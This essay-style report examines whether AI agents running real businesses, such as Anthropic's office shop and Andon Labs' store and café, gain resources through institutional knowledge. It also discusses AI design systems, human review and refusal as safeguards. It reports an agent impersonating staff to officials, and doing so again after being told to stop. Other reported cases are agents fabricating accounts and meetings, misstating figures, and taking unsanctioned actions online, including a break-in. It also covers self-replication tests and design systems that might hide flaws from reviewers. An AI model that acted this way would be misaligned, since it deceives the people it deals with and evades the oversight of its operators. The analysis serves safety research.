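A general-purpose language model is trained on far more text about suppliers, contracts and regulators than any vaccine factory manager has read, but an AI agent built on one has no company, bank account or legal identity of its own. Since 2025 a few firms have given agents the use of these and let them run small businesses with real money. If knowing how institutions work is enough for a competent agent to acquire resources, these agents should do fairly well.

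### A small shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic staff. It could also search the web and keep notes. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

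Andon Labs, which created the simulated vending business Vending-Bench, restocked the shop for an hourly fee. The shop had real customers and took real money, but Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real emails.

The agent Claudius lost money. An employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube started a trend, and Claudius took its steepest loss when it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It was much better at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two firms that sold Dutch products.

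Most of its mistakes had little to do with missing knowledge:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take one for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.
- It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. It announced that it would end discount codes, then went back to offering them within days.
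- For a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

Because nearly everyone got a 25% discount, the shop had to mark up its goods by a third to break even, and the model could surely have explained this if asked.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after recording an invented meeting with Anthropic's security staff, at which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. It attributes many of Claudius's more ordinary mistakes to poor tools and to training that made the model too accommodating.

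### Tools, procedures and an AI manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* account (December 2025) covers a later phase with newer Claude models. Claudius now had a customer database, a stock list showing what it had paid for each item, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to look up a new product's price and delivery date before quoting them. The quoted prices rose and the promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. The agent had been able to search the web from the start, so the procedure mostly made sure that it did.

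Adding a second AI agent as manager helped less. The manager, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it also misstated the distance to the revenue target by $64. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. A third agent, which handled only custom merchandise, was more successful.

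These results can't show which change mattered most, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and roles over the same period. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

The agents remained gullible about law and authority. An engineer suggested a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and the agents drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. They cancelled when another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. That law is well-known trivia, so the model had quite possibly read about it and failed to connect it with the request. In another case, Claudius responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

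Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. One of their tricks was a forged document in which the company's board suspended the manager's powers. This worked because the agents knew what a board is and that managers answer to one, whereas a stock-control program without that knowledge would have kept charging for snacks.

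### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two larger businesses under AI management. Luna, an agent running on Claude, manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate credit card. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the company obtained the permits. Fortune (2026) notes that the staff work for Andon Labs, not the AI, and have guaranteed pay.

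With this standing, Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It interviewed and chose the staff, though it didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that revenue was growing after 13 days and that the store had arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment.

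The store has still lost money. Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks too low, because rent is $250 a day and the other $250 would have to cover stock, wages and AI fees. Reports of the losses conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* cites a New York Times report that the store was "down $62,000" after four months, while an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found $60,000 remaining a month later. Both can be right only if somebody added money. Perhaps one report confused the balance with the loss.

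Luna was also a lax manager. It approved every request for time off, including some that forced the store to close, and responded to 27 late arrivals with reassurance. In August it dismissed an employee for chronic lateness. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that it did so only after Andon Labs reminded it of the staff handbook. Luna had written the handbook four months earlier but no longer had it in memory.

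An agent called Mona, which originally ran on Google's Gemini, manages the café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes the café's first weeks. When given the lease, Mona drew up a task list that included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It hired two baristas and charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in about $4,700 in two weeks, so these two deals may have accounted for more than a quarter of its revenue.

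Mona had much more trouble with routine ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It ordered from another supplier ten times in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It also bought 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee blames the repeat orders on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the agent has no record of it.

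By May the café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time costs, according to an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives a starting budget of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, of which 93.8% had gone by June. By then, Andon Labs had switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A barista found that the new version checked the stock more closely, but most of the menu was unavailable on the day the reporter visited. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

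New cafés run by people often lose money too, and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. But a competent person would probably not have ordered the eggs, or scheduled a driver who had no key to deliver at five on a Sunday morning.

### Identity checks and borrowed names

Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the café's agent, applied for an outdoor seating permit without credentials of its own. Mona could submit the form through a police website because the site didn't require BankID, the electronic identification used by many Swedish services. The police sent the first application back for revision because it included a sketch of a street that Mona had never seen, but a later attempt succeeded.

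Mona wrote to officials at the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it wrote to them under another colleague's name. PYMNTS doesn't report whether this sped anything up. Still, this is probably the clearest case in these trials of institutional knowledge leading to a harmful plan, because Mona impersonated people to take advantage of a plausible belief about how officials respond.

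The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined such obstacles in RepliBench (2025). The tests cover what an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without human help, including the ability to obtain money and computing power. Models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies require and to keep a copy running reliably for a long time. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also ran Anthropic's first shop, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

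Ten attempts is generous for a task like opening an account, since a bank may refuse to deal with an applicant again after one suspicious form. But the models are now old, and an agent may not need to pass the check itself. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives other people's agents access to email, a phone, banking and a browser. Whoever signs up supplies the standing, much as the middlemen in Khan's network did for their customers, but openly and legally.

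Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes Claude agents that bought and sold things for the company's staff. One employee let an agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The employee provided the money and set the limit, so very little could go wrong.

### Actions that nobody approved

Checks on identity and payment offer less protection where an agent can act through a network connection alone. In August 2026 the UK institute reported on 122 runs of AI agents. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. If the rate held elsewhere and the runs were independent, a developer who ran 50 similar tasks would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one run with such an action. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models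 and datasets.

We can learn little about institutional knowledge from either incident. The agents needed technical skill and a network connection, and nobody compared them with equally skilled agents without knowledge of firms or governments. The incidents suggest that a developer who removed such knowledge would still have to control network access.

Even well-meant actions can burden people outside a trial. Willison objects that Mona's experiment wasted the time of police officers and suppliers who had never agreed to take part, and thinks a person should approve any action that affects others. Human approval also makes a trial's results harder to interpret, because some of an agent's apparent success may be its supervisors' work. Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything, and SFGate's reporter thought people were still rubber-stamping Luna's decisions.

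### What decided each outcome

The table classifies the main events by the factor that seems to have mattered most in each. "Judgement" means using available information sensibly, and "persistence" means keeping track of a task over days or weeks. The classifications are rough, and several events could fit under two headings.

| Event | Outcome | Decided mainly by |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sellers of Dutch chocolate milk | Success | Knowledge, through web search |
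| Selling metal cubes below cost | Failure | Judgement: the agent quoted prices without checking costs |
| Fewer loss-making weeks in the later phase | Success | Judgement, with help from procedures and tools |
| Drafting an onion futures contract | Failure until a person intervened | Knowledge, or judgement if the model had read about the law |
| Giving away stock to reporters | Failure | Judgement about who had authority |
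| Opening the store and the café | Success | Standing, which Andon Labs supplied |
| Buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Failure | Knowledge: an operational fact that the staff could have supplied |
| Late and repeated orders at the café | Failure | Persistence |
| Ignoring an employee's lateness for months | Failure | Persistence, since the handbook was missing from memory |
| Getting the outdoor seating permit | Success on a later attempt | Standing: the website didn't ask for BankID |
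| Identity checks in RepliBench | Mostly failure | Standing |
| Unsanctioned internet actions | No business result to judge | Judgement, given network access |

Almost none of the failures came from a lack of general business knowledge. A few came from missing operational facts, most of which the agents could have learned by asking. Larger models and better memory should reduce the failures of judgement and persistence over time, and then standing may become the main limit on what such agents can gain.

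This is evidence against the simple claim that any system that knows enough about institutions will accumulate resources. It is weaker evidence against the version of the claim set out at the beginning, which assumes the system is already competent. An agent that forgets yesterday's order isn't a competent shopkeeper, so its losses don't show what a competent one would do with the same knowledge.

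Profit is also a narrow measure of influence. Mona lost most of its budget but still obtained a permit, supplier accounts and two employees who followed many of its instructions. Its knowledge of hiring and permits clearly helped. The trials can't show whether it could have managed with much less, because every agent in them had this knowledge.

### A fairer comparison

Domain-restricted systems would differ from these agents in behavior as well as knowledge. A design optimizer wouldn't give discounts to be kind or lose track of how many gloves it had ordered. The agents' weaknesses are therefore no reason to feel reassured about a restricted system that later gains access to institutional knowledge. Such a system might combine the reliability of a stock-control program with the information in a company's files. A rule-based program beat most language-model agents at managing vending machines,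 which suggests that this combination could be strong.

A better experiment would use the twin models suggested earlier, which differ only in whether their training data included text about institutions. Researchers could give both twins the same account, memory and tools, and have a human and a simple rule-based program attempt the same work. They could then repeat the trial without the account. If the knowledgeable twin did better only when it had an account, the benefits of knowledge and standing would depend on each other. If the twins did equally well once they had a search tool, withholding the text would have achieved very little.

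Whole businesses are too slow and expensive for this comparison. If the ignorant twin succeeded 30% of the time and the knowledgeable one 50%, researchers would need about 93 attempts from each, or 186 cafés in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Single errands, such as getting a quotation, opening a supplier account or correcting a rejected permit application, are more practical because they take days instead of months and have fairly clear outcomes. Suppliers and officials could agree beforehand to take part, which would answer Willison's objection.

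A cheaper version could start with an existing agent and vary only the operational facts it receives. Half of the attempts might include a page listing the kitchen equipment, the wholesaler's deadlines and the names of the people who approve orders. This would measure how much one page of local facts helps an agent that already has the general knowledge, though it wouldn't show how a system without any understanding of institutions behaves.

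## The people who carry out a restricted system's designs

An AI system that only produces designs doesn't need a company or a bank account, because whoever builds the design already has them. Restricting what the system knows therefore does little to limit the effects of its designs, unless the people who carry them out notice a problem and stop.

The table shows a plausible division of work on the new city's transit network, from the first request to running trains, though cities organize such projects in different ways.

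| Step | Knowledge | Standing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Planners know where people travel and what the city can afford | The transit authority has the legal power to start the project | Planners decide what counts as a good network |
| Review | Engineers know the codes and how similar designs have failed | Licensed engineers can sign the drawings | Engineers choose which assumptions to doubt |
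| Permit | Lawyers and permit staff know which agencies have a say | The authority can apply, and officials can approve | Officials decide on exceptions |
| Finance | Treasury staff know the lenders and their terms | The city can borrow and tax | Lenders and the council decide whether the network is worth the money |
| Purchasing | Buyers know the suppliers, prices and delays | The authority has credit and can sign contracts | Buyers weigh a low bid against a reliable bidder |
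| Construction | Builders have the tacit knowledge that the drawings omit | Contractors have licences and insurance | Site managers decide when to depart from the drawings |
| Operation | Drivers and maintenance crews learn how the network behaves | The authority has an operating licence | Controllers deal with whatever the design didn't anticipate |

The system produces a design after people specify what they need and before they review the result. People do the rest of the work, as they would for a design by human engineers, so nobody has to intend to help an AI system.

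Information also flows back to the design system. A fire officer may ask for another exit, or a contractor may find that the ground won't support a wall. Each change reaches the system as a revised requirement, and how much the system learns depends on how much context is included.

### Drexler's engineering system

In the appendix to his 2015 report, Drexler sketches an engineering system that would remove most of that context. Users talk to a "chat-and-sketch-bot" that can interpret diagrams, the user's language and the vocabulary of one engineering field. The bot turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator then converts these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task for the engineering modules to work from.

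Some of those modules generate candidate designs, partly from a catalogue of earlier solutions. Others score the candidates with help from physical simulations. A curator adds a design to the catalogue if it is new and performs well. Another component translates results back for the user and can report that a requirement is ambiguous, contradicts another or can't be met. The human-interface layer does no engineering.

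For a transit station, the specification might include lines like these, with invented figures:

| What the design modules receive | Why the planners wrote it |
|---|---|
| The station must fit in a strip 22 metres wide | The city owns that much land |
| No part may weigh more than 40 tonnes | A bridge on the road from the port has a weight limit |
| No loud work from 19:00 to 07:00 | A noise by-law applies |
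| At most 3,000 tonnes of steel in the first year | The council releases the money in instalments |
| Everyone must be able to leave the platform within four minutes | The fire code requires it |

The modules would never see the right-hand column, but modules that had also learned about cities could guess parts of it from clues in the numbers. A three-digit number carries about ten bits, so 200 of them could carry 2,000 bits, a hundred times the 20 bits that the ten facts in the earlier example required. The protection comes mostly from the modules' lack of any background for interpreting the numbers.

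Revisions to the specification are more revealing. Suppose the modules report that no station fits the specification, and the planners widen the strip to 26 metres but leave the steel limit alone. The change gives the modules evidence that the city can get more land but not more steel. Drexler's resets could prevent this if they happened after every design run instead of every project, because the modules would never see two versions of the specification. However, each search would then have to start again from the catalogue.

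The interface is harder to restrict. If a planner says the council won't accept demolitions on the east side, the chat-and-sketch-bot must understand this well enough to draw a boundary. A good deal of institutional knowledge therefore moves to the interface instead of leaving the system, along with the knowledge of people that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. Human engineers could write the specifications themselves, but more slowly. Drexler's later essay, *The Platform*, seems to take the opposite approach, describing design systems that have deep knowledge of human preferences and talk with users to clarify their goals.

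He also concedes that a system could match his template and still be unacceptably risky. Circuit design and strategic planning both involve working backward from a goal to the means of achieving it, and he sees no sharp boundary between them. The specification limits what the modules know about the city, but not how cleverly they optimize the score.

### Novices in a laboratory

Even good advice can be hard to carry out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in summer 2025 working on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them language models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Everyone received goals but no instructions,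 and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among those who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. The group with language models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

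Too few people finished the core sequence for the main comparison to be very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' records suggest why the benefit was modest. People with language models requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones, partly because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does.

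The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones, so it probably understates what current models could add. It also tested only part of the path from design to result. The organizers supplied the building, equipment and materials, so participants did not have to buy supplies or set up a laboratory. Their work corresponds to construction in the transit table, after somebody else has handled permits, finance and purchasing. We can therefore learn very little about institutional knowledge from the results. They do suggest that the same advice helps a novice much less than it helps an implementer with experienced staff, such as a transit authority.

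### How often reviewers catch errors

Experienced staff also have to notice when the advice is wrong. Much of the controlled research on this concerns doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

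That improvement hides some harmful changes of mind:

| Case | At least one source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The physician was wrong and the AI right: the physician switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician was right and the AI wrong: the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

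Overall, physicians kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases, or about 65%. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't randomly assign convincing sources. Harder questions may have made the physicians less sure and the sources more persuasive.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments by medical experts in pathology, or about 7%. This rate looks much lower than the dermatology study's because it counts every assessment, including those where the advice was right. Counted the same way, the dermatology rate would be about 2%. When the pathology experts changed their minds to follow the AI, they corrected only 29 mistakes, fewer than the 38 they introduced. Time pressure didn't make the errors caused by wrong advice more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

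Explanations don't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also helps. The dermatologists had done that, but an engineer who checks a station doesn't usually design another one first, so the 65% figure may make ordinary reviewers look better than they are.

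An engineer who signs a drawing may be legally responsible for it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Engineers can also check a design with an independent calculation, which a doctor answering a written question can't do.

The errors in these studies were mostly accidents or simple biases. A design system with bad aims might choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss, and the people most likely to catch accidental errors might not catch those. Withholding knowledge about the reviewers from the system could still help, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued.

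### Refusing to take part

Even if reviewers miss a flaw, a plan that needs many people can fail because some of them object. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes this argument about illegitimate attempts to take power. Such attempts have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, who could stop them by refusing. Anthropic worries that AI systems could do the work instead, so it asks Claude to refuse to help, as one of the "many hands" such attempts need, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

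*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often people refuse dishonest instructions. In one experiment, participants wrote instructions for somebody else to report die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Other participants and four language models then carried out the instructions. A similar experiment used income reports with a tax that went to charity. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25–40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although they were paid to comply, while the models carried out about 60–95%.

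Suppose a dishonest plan needs one person at each of the seven steps in the transit table, and each person has a 40% chance of complying. The chance that all seven comply is about 0.16%. But if the planner can approach up to three people for each step and nobody reports it, the chance of filling all seven rises to 18%. Refusal is therefore much more effective when the people who refuse also tell someone about the request.

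These rates come from cases involving small sums of money and obvious lies. For most people who carry out a harmful design, the wrongdoing would be less obvious. The single interchange gives whoever controls it a hold over the city, but the engineers find that it has enough capacity, the lenders like the lower cost, and the buyers see an ordinary order for concrete. Nobody has asked any of them to do anything wrong. Many of Iraq's suppliers were in a similar position. People can refuse to take part in harm only if they recognize it, so splitting a project into narrow jobs makes refusal a weaker safeguard.

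### Capabilities divided between people and machines

The people in the table can also make a restricted system more dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that combine three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, they make and carry out plans, and they have strategic awareness. He includes engineering among those tasks, so a restricted design system could have the first property without the other two.

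A person could supply what the system lacks. Someone who wanted power over the city and knew which officials to approach could ask the system for the cheapest network with a single interchange, then buy the land around that interchange. The system would need no information about land or officials. This combination of person and system might also appear sooner than a single system with all three properties, because it requires less from the AI.

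A divided arrangement may be less dangerous, for several reasons. A person can direct only so many projects at once, and their messages with the system leave records. Police and regulators also know how to investigate people. More importantly, the person has their own aims. Carlsmith's main concern is a system that seeks power for unintended aims, and a person who understands what such a system is doing has little reason to help it.

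The more convincing view therefore depends on whether the design system or its user has bad aims. If the system has bad aims and its users are honest, the users are a useful safeguard against visible harms but a poor one against subtle harms. If a user has bad aims, that user already has the institutional knowledge, so withholding it from the system achieves almost nothing. Developers would instead need to control who can use the system and which designs it will produce.

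The way people give instructions matters too. When participants in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues reported the results themselves, about 95% were honest. About 75% of those who delegated by writing explicit rules for a program asked for honest reports, compared with about 15% of those who set a dial between accuracy and profit. A person who gives an optimizer a goal is in much the same position as the people with the dial, and may get a harmful plan that they would not have written themselves.

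### When agents do the buying and checking

Companies have begun using AI agents to buy supplies and prepare permit applications. If agents took over these steps in the transit project, people would no longer provide several of the safeguards described above.

Refusal would probably become rarer. At the experiments' 95% compliance rate, all seven steps would go ahead about 70% of the time. Those experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. Compliance fell the most when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, but developers can't write such a ban for a harm they haven't thought of. Anthropic's document acknowledges that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a catastrophe without breaking any of its absolute rules. An agent that buys concrete for the interchange could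 therefore contribute to harm without knowing it, just as a human buyer could.

Agents may also share blind spots. Suppose a design has five serious errors and a reviewer catches each with a probability of two in three:

| Reviewers | Chance of catching all five errors |
|---|---|
| One | 13% |
| Two who make independent mistakes | 55% |
| Two who always miss the same errors | 13% |

Two agents running on the same model could be close to the last row of the table, as the shop agent and its AI manager were in Anthropic's trial. Agents from different developers would probably be better, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

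*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that a wrong judgement by an agent in a business process may carry over into execution, evaluation and later plans. For example, a purchasing agent might misread a drawing and order the wrong beams. A second agent that compares the delivery with the order would find that they match and miss the mistake.

Agents would also bring institutional knowledge back into the system. A purchasing agent has to know the suppliers and have some standing to place orders. If it can exchange messages freely with the design system, the developers have joined the parts they meant to keep separate. A fixed format for those messages, such as a list of parts in one direction and delivery times in the other, would preserve some of the separation.

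Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes controlling very capable AI systems the way institutions already organize large projects, through authority, delegation, accountability and review. Review and limited authority seem fairly easy to apply to agents, and agents may leave better records than people do. Accountability is harder, because an agent has no licence or savings to lose. A person would still have to answer for its decisions, and would need enough time to understand them. If agents prepared 200 contracts a day for one official to sign, the official would have less than two and a half minutes for each.
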